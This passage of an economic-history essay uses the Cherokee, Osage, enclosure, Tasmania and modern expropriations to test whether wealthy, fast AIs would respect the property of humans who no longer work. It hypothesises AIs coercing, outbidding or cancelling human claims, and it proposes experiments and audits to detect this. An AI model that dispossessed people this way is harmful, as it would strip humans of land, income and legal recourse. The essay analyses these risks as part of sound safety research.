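The American record fits the model in outline. In 1784 the new government was broke and had no standing army, and according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, it made treaties because it could not afford to take land by force. From 1790 to 1840, Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports, treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises two explanations from Anderson and McChesney. Farming peoples in the East had clear land rights that their neighbours recognised, which made bargaining cheap,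 whereas the Plains peoples followed the bison and had trouble enforcing any boundary. And a standing army made fighting cheaper for the settlers while creating officers whose careers depended on it. (The two magazines date this army differently, one to the Mexican War of the 1840s and the other to the years after the Civil War.)

A newer study, *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026), puts less of the blame on the state. It collects records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870, and small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts. The killing stopped when state institutions arrived. But people could still lose their land after that, because a state can also dispossess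 them in an orderly way.

The legal scholar Eric Kades doubts that colonists had a clean choice between raiding and trading. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) describes a range of methods between the two, which colonists mixed to get land at the lowest total cost, a process Kades calls "efficient expropriation". In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from Native Americans, so settlers could not bid against one another and drive up the price. Settlement itself also did much to lower the cost by spreading disease and thinning out the game. Kades thinks colonists would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper.

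*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models how settlers and the people living on the land bargain over it. Settlers first choose how much harm to do, from disruption upwards, and the people living on the land choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and if they reject it, war follows. In this model, settlers use violence before they negotiate because it lets them pay less. Outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the payment.

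In a fast economy, a company could weaken an owner's bargaining position without intending to. If its cooling plant dries out the herder's pasture, she will accept less for the land. Supporters could help her too, if some AIs were willing to pay for her lawyers.

### The Cherokee

By the 1820s the Cherokee had adopted most of the institutions that white Americans claimed to respect. *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart 1995) found that a majority of Cherokee households produced more food than they needed. The Cherokee founded a capital, New Echota, in 1825, and Georgia Public Broadcasting reports that the court there heard more than 250 cases, mostly simple disputes over property and inheritance. Their National Council told the United States it would refuse any further request for land, and made selling national land a capital crime.

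None of this made Georgia more willing to leave the Cherokee alone. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*, the written constitution they adopted in 1827 further antagonised Georgians who wanted them gone. The Cherokee looked as if they meant to stay, because they were settling down, keeping records and refusing to sell their land.

Then prospectors found gold, in 1828 according to the National Park Service's *Preludes to the Trail of Tears*. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gold Rush* says thousands of prospectors were arriving by late 1829. The following spring, a newspaper reported 4,000 miners on one creek. Gold was only one cause of what followed. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 that it would obtain the land, cotton planters also wanted it, and in December 1828, before the rush, the state legislature voted to extend Georgia's laws over it. Georgia also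 barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in its courts.

Georgia surveyed the Cherokees' land and gave it away by lottery in 1832, while they were still living on it. Stuart, a blogger who took his figures from the display at New Echota, writes that about 85,000 people competed for 18,000 lots of 160 acres, and 133,000 for 35,000 gold lots of 40 acres. As many as 53,000 people therefore won land, in a state with fewer than 300,000 white inhabitants.

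In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no right to impose its laws on the Cherokee. President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling, as Tennessee History for Kids' *New Echota (GA)* recounts, and two years later the missionary who had brought the case lost his house to a lottery winner.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the land for $5 million and territory in the West. They had no authority from the principal chief, John Ross, and the Cherokee Nation rejected the treaty. The Senate ratified it by one vote, according to the Georgia Historical Society's *1852 Dahlonega Gold Coin*, and the government removed the Cherokee by force in 1838. *March of Tears* (profleroy, 2018) gives the area as 7,882,240 acres, so the $5 million came to 63 cents an acre, at a time when the federal government was selling its own land for at least $1.25 an acre.

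*The Price of Cherokee Removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that considerably fewer people died in the removal than the 4,000 usually cited. It also finds that removal cost the Cherokee more, as a share of one year's output, than any major war has cost Americans. The largest part of that cost was land they were not paid for.

### Was removal a mistake for the takers?

Assadi doesn't think the Cherokee case shows that a rational AI would rob humans. He contrasts Jackson's policy with that of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could part with the rest. Assadi says this was working with the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, and that abandoning it lost other tribes' trust and led to costlier wars later.

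The later wars are consistent with his account, since battles became more common than treaties after 1840. But Anderson and McChesney attribute the same change to a standing army and the vaguer land rights of the Plains peoples. We can't tell which mattered more, because we can't observe how the century would have gone without the Cherokee removal.

A bigger difficulty is that Americans had different stakes in the decision. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total cost of removal. Spread over a population of about 13 million, the $5 million purchase price came to less than 40 cents per person. A Georgian who won 160 acres received land worth $200 at the federal price. Removal could easily have been a loss for the country as a whole while greatly benefiting the people who pushed for it. If one group of AIs could take the herder's valley while all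 AIs shared the damage to confidence in property, that group might do so for the same reason.

Filan also objected on AXRP that even Jefferson's policy took most of the land. Assadi described it as a "semi-coerced sale", with ploughs and training offered as inducements, and agreed that it was economically rational, though he did not claim it was just. So Assadi's example of a sensible policy towards a weaker people includes taking most of what they had. An AI that followed it might leave the herder a tenth of her pasture and give her the technology to survive on it, without doing anything that Assadi regards as irrational.

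Assadi also argues that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. When the Mongols conquered China, they planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Filan replied that the Romans often enslaved people who refused to surrender, but conceded that they had not taken most of the land in Gaul.

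In these examples, the conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The Spanish kept Aztec nobles because it made the country easier to run, and the Mongols spared Chinese farmers because living farmers pay taxes. Neither reason would protect humans in an economy that can run itself, because it would not need them as administrators or taxpayers.

### The Osage

The Osage show that people can keep their claim after something valuable is discovered and still not be protected by it. In the 1870s they used the proceeds from selling their land in Kansas to buy about 1.5 million acres in what is now Oklahoma. Some Osage leaders favoured the land because it was hilly and stony, and they expected settlers to leave alone what they couldn't plough.

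In 1897 drillers struck oil there. The Osage had bought the land, so they had a stronger title than most tribes and more room to negotiate when Congress began dividing reservations into private plots. The Osage Allotment Act of 1906 split the surface among 2,229 people, roughly 660 acres each, but left the minerals underground in common ownership. Each person received an equal share of the mineral income, called a headright. Oil companies had to pay for leases, and by the mid-1920s a single headright brought in about $13,000 a year, many times an ordinary American wage.

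The headrights remained valid, but officials presumed that Osage people, especially those of mostly Osage ancestry, could not manage money. County courts appointed guardians for many of them, usually local white lawyers and businessmen. A guardian could charge a grown woman large fees, use her money to buy her a car from his own garage at twice the price, or refuse to let her spend her own income. In 1921 Congress limited many Osage adults to $1,000 a quarter from their accounts.

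Others turned to murder. An outsider generally couldn't buy a headright from an Osage who lacked a government certificate of competency, but he could inherit one. William Hale, a rich cattleman, had a nephew married to an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart. Her relatives died one after another, by shooting, by a bomb and probably by poison, and their headrights passed towards her household. Investigators counted at least two dozen suspicious Osage deaths in the early 1920s, and many historians think the true number was far higher. A jury convicted Hale in 1929. By then Congress had barred non-Indians from inheriting headrights from people of at least half Osage ancestry.

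The Osage still own their mineral estate. In 2011, 105 years after the Act that created the headrights, the federal government paid them $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged their money. A remedy that slow would come too late to help in an era that might last only a year or two.

The Osage headright closely resembles the citizen's share that some people propose for humans, which its owner couldn't sell and no AI could buy. The ban on sales protected the Osage from swindlers who wanted to buy their headrights, but it also gave the worst of their neighbours a reason to become their guardians or heirs.

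### English enclosure

People in English villages had long held different rights to the same common land. One farmer might graze ten sheep, a cottager might keep a cow, and a labourer's family might gather firewood. Banner describes such systems as organised by function. Between roughly 1500 and 1900, governments across Europe and many of its colonies replaced them with systems organised by space, in which one owner controls everything within a boundary.

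Better farming made undivided commons look wasteful, and landowners asked Parliament for permission to break them up. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, mostly between 1750 and 1850, covering around a fifth of England. It usually expected consent from the owners of at least three quarters of the land by value. If the lord of the manor and three large farmers owned 80 per cent of a village by value, those four could meet the threshold even if the 60 smallholders who owned the rest objected.

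Commissioners then surveyed the village and heard claims. Anyone who could prove a legal right to the common received a plot, or sometimes money, in exchange for it. Smallholders got their share too, but they had to pay for fencing and part of the legal costs, and many sold their land. If a cottager rented his home, the grazing right often belonged to the cottage, so the compensation went to his landlord. A labourer who had gathered firewood all his life because nobody had stopped him normally received nothing.

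Historians still argue about how many poor families had used the commons and how much they lost. It is clearer that Parliament compensated people for rights they could prove and mostly ignored uses that rested only on habit, though some enclosure acts set aside a little land to provide fuel for the poor.

This was an orderly process under the same courts that protected the country's dukes and bankers, and it did not frighten them because it threatened no registered estate. A family that fishes a remote shore without a deed should find it more worrying than the Cherokee case, because it required no lawless president or racial hatred, only a rise in the value of the land and a procedure that counted acres instead of people.

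### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything clearly benefited the takers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its tools and techniques. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians were among the least technologically advanced people in the world. They lived in family bands without a common government, so nobody could sign a treaty for all of them.

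The land became valuable to the British as sheep pasture, and by the 1820s flocks were spreading across the hunting grounds. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered attacks. The colonial government then moved the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them died. By 1847 only 47 were left. (Descendants of the first Tasmanians still live in the state, many of them through women who had lived with seal hunters on smaller islands.)

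They could bargain, at least by the end, so Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible is too strong. George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial governor employed for the purpose, travelled among the remaining bands in the early 1830s and talked them into leaving. In 1846 some of the people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had freely given up their country under an agreement with the governor. But they had no court to hold the governor to his word, and they had nothing the colony still needed.

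On AXRP, Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become just as large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expected the two to have long shared a system of property by then. That might well be true of the woman with shares. It is less clear for people such as the herder, who may never have registered anything. Claims that rest on local custom could be missing from the fast economy's records, much as the Tasmanians' claims were missing from those of the British.

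### What separated the claims that lasted

| | Recorded title | Courts that enforced it | Buyer needed the holders' consent | Holders controlled the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | Yes, by treaty | Ruled for them, without effect | In form only | In part | Lost the land |
| Osage | Yes, by purchase | For the title, but seldom for the income | Yes, for oil leases | Often not | Kept the minerals; many lost income and some their lives |
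| English landowners | Yes | Yes | Yes, weighted by value | Yes | Received land or money |
| English customary users | Mostly not | Seldom | No | Had none to control | Lost the use of the commons |
| Tasmanians | No | No | No | Had none to control | Lost everything |

Five groups are too few to prove anything, and they differ in many other ways. The Osage case, for example, came a lifetime after the Cherokee removal, when the country's politics were different. Still, no group in the table did well without a recorded title, though the Cherokee had one and did badly anyway.

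Recorded title is the easiest of these protections to prepare in advance. A government could register the herder's pasture and the family's fishing rights now, while nobody objects and surveying is the only real expense. But the register would have to cover whatever later becomes valuable. The Osage, for example, grew rich because the 1906 Act dealt with minerals separately from the surface. The herder would want her water and sunlight registered as well as her grass. She could hardly register a right to a tolerable temperature, though, so heat from a distant power plant could drive her out without infringing any right recorded in her deed.

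Court rulings matter only if somebody enforces them. AI judges could hear the herder's case in minutes and for almost nothing, which would greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer today. But if the company that wants the valley owns the machines that enforce judgments, a ruling in her favour may have no more effect than the one the Cherokee won. Machines could also be more reliable enforcers than Jackson was, if their makers built them to obey courts and nobody could easily change that.

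The price depends most on whether the buyer needs the owner's consent. In the earlier example, the power company with better machines would pay the herder at most $2,000. If it could not use force and needed her consent, the price would be between the $200,000 the valley is worth to her and the $1 million it is worth to the company. She could also refuse. Because one owner's refusal can hold up a power line that crosses a thousand properties, lawmakers might respond with a majority rule like the English one. If that rule counted votes by land value, and AIs and their owners held 99 per cent of that value, a project could go ahead even if every human smallholder in the region objected.

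Control over one's own money may be the hardest protection to keep. The officials who appointed guardians for the Osage could say they were protecting people who didn't understand finance. An AI court could say the same about any human, and with much better evidence. If the economy doubles in the month a person needs to consider an offer, she really is a poor manager of a valley worth $1 million. She would need a fast agent anyway, and an agent she chose could easily become a guardian she can't dismiss. The law could at least require that an agent gain nothing from her death or from a finding that she is incompetent. Congress took a similar step for the Osage in 1925, after the murders.

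## Does one legal system protect owners who no longer contribute?

Hanson and Assadi both expect owners who do no work to be safe if they share a legal system with those who do. Hanson bases this on a comparison with retirees, and Assadi on each owner's fear of being dispossessed next. Governments have often taken property from people in their own legal systems who lived on rents, savings or state payments, so we can test both arguments against these cases.

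A total seizure of property threatens owners in general, including people who are still producing, so nobody can count on keeping anything. If the seizure is selective and falls on a clearly defined group, such as landlords or princes, everyone outside that group may decide they have nothing to fear. Assadi's thought experiment about Alaska describes a selective seizure, but his main historical evidence, War Communism, was a total one.

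### Soviet Russia, 1918–21

The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and began confiscating property almost at once. They nationalised the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 had extended state ownership to workshops with one or two workers, according to *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012). Peasant communities took over most of the landed estates. The government also requisitioned the peasants' grain for far less than its market value.

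Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate output for each year as a percentage of its level in 1913:

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
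| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |

Assadi's figures are about right. From 1917 to 1921, large-scale industry shrank by 78 per cent and agriculture by 44 per cent. Small workshops still produced about half their pre-war output in 1921.

Markevich and Harrison doubt that Russia's civil war explains most of the collapse. Half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought and by 12 per cent in provinces that saw no fighting. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they say there is still no definitive study. They also report the historian Lars Lih's point that peasants already had little reason to grow a surplus, because the towns had almost nothing to sell them.

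War Communism is good evidence that seizing nearly everything ruins an economy, but much weaker evidence that an economy needs to protect its idle owners. Recovery began in 1922, after the government had again allowed small private industry and private trade, which let peasants sell what they grew. By 1927–28 national income was 10 per cent higher than in 1913, although income per person was still slightly lower. Output recovered even though the old landlords and factory owners had got nothing back.

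The Bolsheviks used their 1918 constitution to declare that those who did not work should not eat, and to take the vote away from people who lived on interest or rent. Assadi told Filan that such a norm is bad for anyone who plans to retire. But few Russian workers owned shares or rental land, so the rule didn't threaten any retirement they could expect.

A later Soviet seizure fits Assadi's argument less well. In the early 1930s, Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their farms and join collectives. Markevich and Harrison estimate that national income per head rose by 1 per cent between 1930 and 1932, while consumption per head fell by 14 per cent. Famine killed about six million people. They attribute the difference from 1918 partly to the strength of the state, which could now take food from peasants and give it to soldiers and industrial workers. Even a very broad seizure may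 therefore leave total output intact if the taker is well enough organised, as a government run by capable AIs might be.

### Japanese landlords after 1945

Under the American-led occupation, Japan's government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords leased out, and any that resident landlords leased out beyond one hectare (three in Hokkaido). It resold the land to the tenants. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, puts the total at 2 million hectares and finds that the average share of farmland worked by its owners rose from 57 to 89 per cent within a few years.

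The government did pay landlords, at a set price of about 760 yen for a tenth of a hectare of average rice land, which produced around 300 kilograms of rice a year. At the official price in autumn 1945, that rice was worth 300 yen, so the payment equalled the value of about two and a half harvests. But the land price stayed fixed while the price of rice rose about fortyfold. By 1950, according to Ouchi in *The Japanese Land Reform*, the land price was worth about 5 per cent of one year's harvest. Landlords who took government bonds earned 3.6 per cent interest, in a period when consumer prices rose by 73 per cent in a single year.

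Ouchi concludes that landlords lost their property with almost no compensation. Millions of them had depended entirely on rents. Many were well educated and found posts in village offices or farm cooperatives, but some became paupers. Landlords sued, arguing that the reform violated their constitutional property rights, but the Supreme Court ruled against them.

Taiwan carried out a similar reform in 1953 and also priced land at two and a half harvests. It paid mostly in bonds denominated in rice or sweet potatoes, and the rest in shares of state companies. Taiwan Review contrasted these bonds with Japan's, which inflation had made look "almost like confiscation". A forced sale of the herder's valley could likewise compensate her or come close to confiscation, depending on whether her instalments kept pace with rents.

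The reform did not scare off Japanese investors, at least not for long. The economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Economists disagree about what the reform did for farming itself. Kitamura finds that places with more owner-farmers bought more of the cheap power tillers that appeared in the late 1950s. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, finds little effect on farm output. The most hostile account, *The Fable of Land Reform*, treats a lease as a kind of loan in which a local investor provided the land and could evict a farmer who didn't pay. It argues that the reform slowed the growth of farm productivity by effectively banning such leases. Even that effect would be much milder than the collapse in Russia.

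None of these findings rules out some general damage to confidence. Kitamura compares municipalities with one another, and a fear that affected all of Japan equally would not show up in such a comparison. Still, shopkeepers and manufacturers could see where this seizure stopped. A foreign army had ordered it, it applied to leased farmland, and a law of 1952 froze the new pattern of ownership. (Landlords weren't the only rich people to lose, since the government also imposed a one-off wealth tax with a top rate of 90 per cent.)

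### India's princes

Like the rulers of Hyderabad, other Indian princes kept their lands under the British. When the British left, more than 500 princes ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent. Between 1947 and 1949, those whose states joined India handed over their powers and territory. In return, most of the important ones kept their titles and private property and received tax-free yearly payments called privy purses, which India's constitution guaranteed.

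By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, less than a tenth of a rupee per Indian. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to abolish them anyway, as a relic of privilege. Her constitutional amendment failed in the upper house by a fraction of a vote. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes by decree, but the Supreme Court struck the decree down. Gandhi called an election, won by a landslide, and had the constitution amended in December 1971 to end the payments without compensation.

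The princes kept their palaces and other private property, though taxes and limits on landholding took much of it over time. There is little sign that cancelling their privy purses frightened other owners, and investment rose as a share of India's national income during the 1970s. But nobody can isolate the effect of the cancellation, because Indira Gandhi's government had also nationalised the largest private banks in 1969.

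The princes did better under foreign rulers than under a parliament elected by their own former subjects. The British had needed them as allies, but the new republic no longer needed them once they had given up their states. The legal system they shared with the majority gave them a written guarantee, which the majority could repeal. The tenant's basic income could be repealed in the same way, even if a constitution promised it. The palaces suggest that property a person already holds lasts longer than a yearly payment from the state.

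### Pension savings in Argentina and Hungary

The pension takeovers are different because most of the people who lost property were still working. Argentina had let workers save for retirement in private accounts since 1994. In October 2008, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over the accounts, and Congress agreed within weeks. More than nine million people had accounts, together worth roughly $25–30 billion, or about 8 per cent of a year's national income. The state promised them a state pension instead.

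The Buenos Aires stock market fell by about a fifth in two days. The fall came during the worst month of the global financial crisis, so the announcement was not the only cause. Investment dropped in 2009, as it did in most countries, and rebounded in 2010. But by late 2011 Argentines were buying so many dollars that the government restricted sales. High inflation and unreliable official statistics had also damaged trust by then. In 2012 the government seized a majority of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol, and later paid Repsol about $5 billion in bonds.

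In Hungary, about three million people held private pension accounts worth some 3 trillion forints, around 10 per cent of national income. In late 2010, Viktor Orbán's government told them that anyone who stayed in a private fund would stop earning a state pension. About 97 per cent moved their savings to the state. The move was legally voluntary, but few could afford to refuse. The government used most of the money to reduce its debt and cover current spending. Those who moved got state pension rights and a refund of any gains above inflation.

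Credit agencies cut Hungary's bonds to junk status between November 2011 and January 2012, and investment stayed weak until 2013. The government had also imposed special taxes on banks, retailers, and energy and telephone companies, which gave investors other reasons to worry. Poland was evidently not deterred by Hungary's experience, since in 2014 its government moved about half of the assets in private pension funds to the state.

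Hungary left voluntary pension funds alone, although they invested in much the same things as the compulsory ones. People whose assets the law keeps in a special type of account therefore aren't necessarily safe just because others own the same assets.

### Owners who kept their property

Most idle owners in stable democracies suffer no such loss. An American can retire at 65 and live for thirty years on shares in companies she never worked for. Americans hold tens of trillions of dollars in retirement savings, far more than the princes' purses were worth, and no government has tried to seize those savings. This is the best evidence for Hanson's comparison, and it covers far more people than all the seizures described here except the Soviet ones.

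It leaves out the countries where the system broke down. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after 1917, as did most in China after 1949. Owners can also lose heavily without any seizure. Prices in Britain more than tripled during the 1970s, so a fixed income lost over two thirds of its purchasing power.

Under a milder rule for inactive owners, American states generally take custody of a bank or investment account after three to five years without contact from the owner, who can claim it back later. This does little harm when legislators and owners live at the same speed. But if legislators running at 1,000 times human speed kept the three-year limit and counted it in their own subjective time, they could treat a human's shares as abandoned after 26 hours without contact.

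### Did selective seizure frighten everyone else?

| Who lost property | What they received | Could most people expect to be in that position? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian owners, 1918–21 | Nothing, or far below market price for grain | Most people already were | National income more than halved from 1917 to 1921 |
| Japanese landlords | About a twentieth of one harvest, at 1950 prices | No | Rapid growth from the mid-1950s |
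| Indian princes | Nothing for the cancelled payments | No | Investment rose as a share of national income |
| Argentine savers | A promised state pension | Yes | Shares fell; investment fell, then recovered; later exchange controls |
| Hungarian savers | State pension rights and some cash | Yes | Junk credit rating; weak investment until 2013 |

The signs of alarm are clearest where the victims were ordinary workers and the sums were large. There is little sign of alarm in Japan or India, where most people could be confident that they would never be landlords or princes. Five cases with so many other factors involved can't establish a rule, but they suggest that owners worry more when the victims resemble them. The coordination argument therefore gives humans much more reason to expect protection from total seizure than from selective seizure.

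Assadi could reply that selective seizures did damage confidence, but too slightly for anyone to notice. That might well be true in India's case. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, payments of 48 million rupees a year were worth about 960 million rupees. If the country's wealth was three times its national income of more than 400 billion rupees, a loss of confidence that cost owners 0.08 per cent of their wealth would have outweighed the whole gain from the seizure, and no economist could have detected a loss that small.

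But Indira Gandhi couldn't detect the damage either. The fear of damaging confidence restrains a government only if it expects the damage to be large enough to notice. AIs might forecast such damage better than politicians do. They might also be better at designing a seizure clearly limited to humans, which would reduce the damage.

English law provides a much longer example. For centuries, a woman's money and movable goods became her husband's when she married, though rich families used trusts to get round the rule for their daughters. Parliament ended the rule mainly through acts passed in 1870 and 1882. By then Britain had become the world's leading industrial economy, with some of the world's most secure property, and the rule had not made businessmen fear for their own factories. Owners could evidently live with a property system that excluded women when they married, because it was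 clear whom the rule covered and men did not expect it to cover them.

### Why retirees are unusually safe

Unlike the landlords and princes, retirees cast a large share of the votes and have working children to speak up for them, and almost every worker hopes to retire.

Japanese landlords could vote, but tenants far outnumbered them. Elected commissions carried out the reform in more than 11,000 cities, towns and villages, and each commission normally had five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who worked their own land. Williamson (1951) writes in *Land Reform in Japan* that the ordinary tenant had never imagined being able to buy a farm, let alone lease one out. The princes were a few hundred families who inherited their position.

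The pension savers had all three protections and lost their accounts anyway. They got a replacement because neither government dared to leave millions of voters with nothing. Both states also kept paying people who had already retired. Votes and family ties seem to have guaranteed savers some compensation, but not the accounts themselves.

Humans in a fast economy might have none of these protections, which would put them closer to the princes than to today's pensioners. Assadi told Filan that he didn't want to rely too much on the comparison with retirees, because humans have special norms about old people. His argument instead requires AIs to see themselves and humans as members of the same group, owners who have become obsolete. AIs would be more likely to do so if they owned the same shares as humans and kept them in the same accounts.

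### What would count as evidence about AIs

Researchers could test whether AIs group obsolete AIs with inactive humans. In a simulated economy, working AI agents would vote on whether to cancel the claims of owners who no longer produce anything. Some of these owners would be older AI models and others humans. A third set would be owners chosen by an arbitrary mark, such as an account number ending in seven.

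If the agents protected all three groups, that would support Assadi. If they protected the older models but cancelled the humans' claims, they would have found a boundary that kept their own retirement safe. If they voted against the owners with the arbitrary mark, that would suggest that any clear boundary is enough for agents to dispossess a group, even one with no history of hostility.

The experiment should also vary what the agents believe about their own future. For example, half of them could be told that a better model will replace them in the next round. If that made them more protective of older models but not of humans, they would fear being next, but this fear would be too narrow to help humans. If it didn't change any of their votes, something else would be restraining them, perhaps training not to steal. That might keep humans safe too, but it would be evidence for good values,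 not for the coordination argument.

Everyday business could provide evidence sooner. An AI system that replaces another may inherit its unpaid bills and unfulfilled promises, including promises to people who have nothing more to sell. Auditors could check whether the new system keeps those promises as reliably as it pays suppliers it still needs. They could also check whether AI fund managers try to find clients who have stopped responding, or let fees empty those clients' accounts.

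A good record would be encouraging, but it would come from AIs that own nothing and are subject to human courts. Assadi's argument is about wealthy AIs, so the most informative cases would be those in which an AI could lawfully gain by cancelling a human's claim and no human could punish it.
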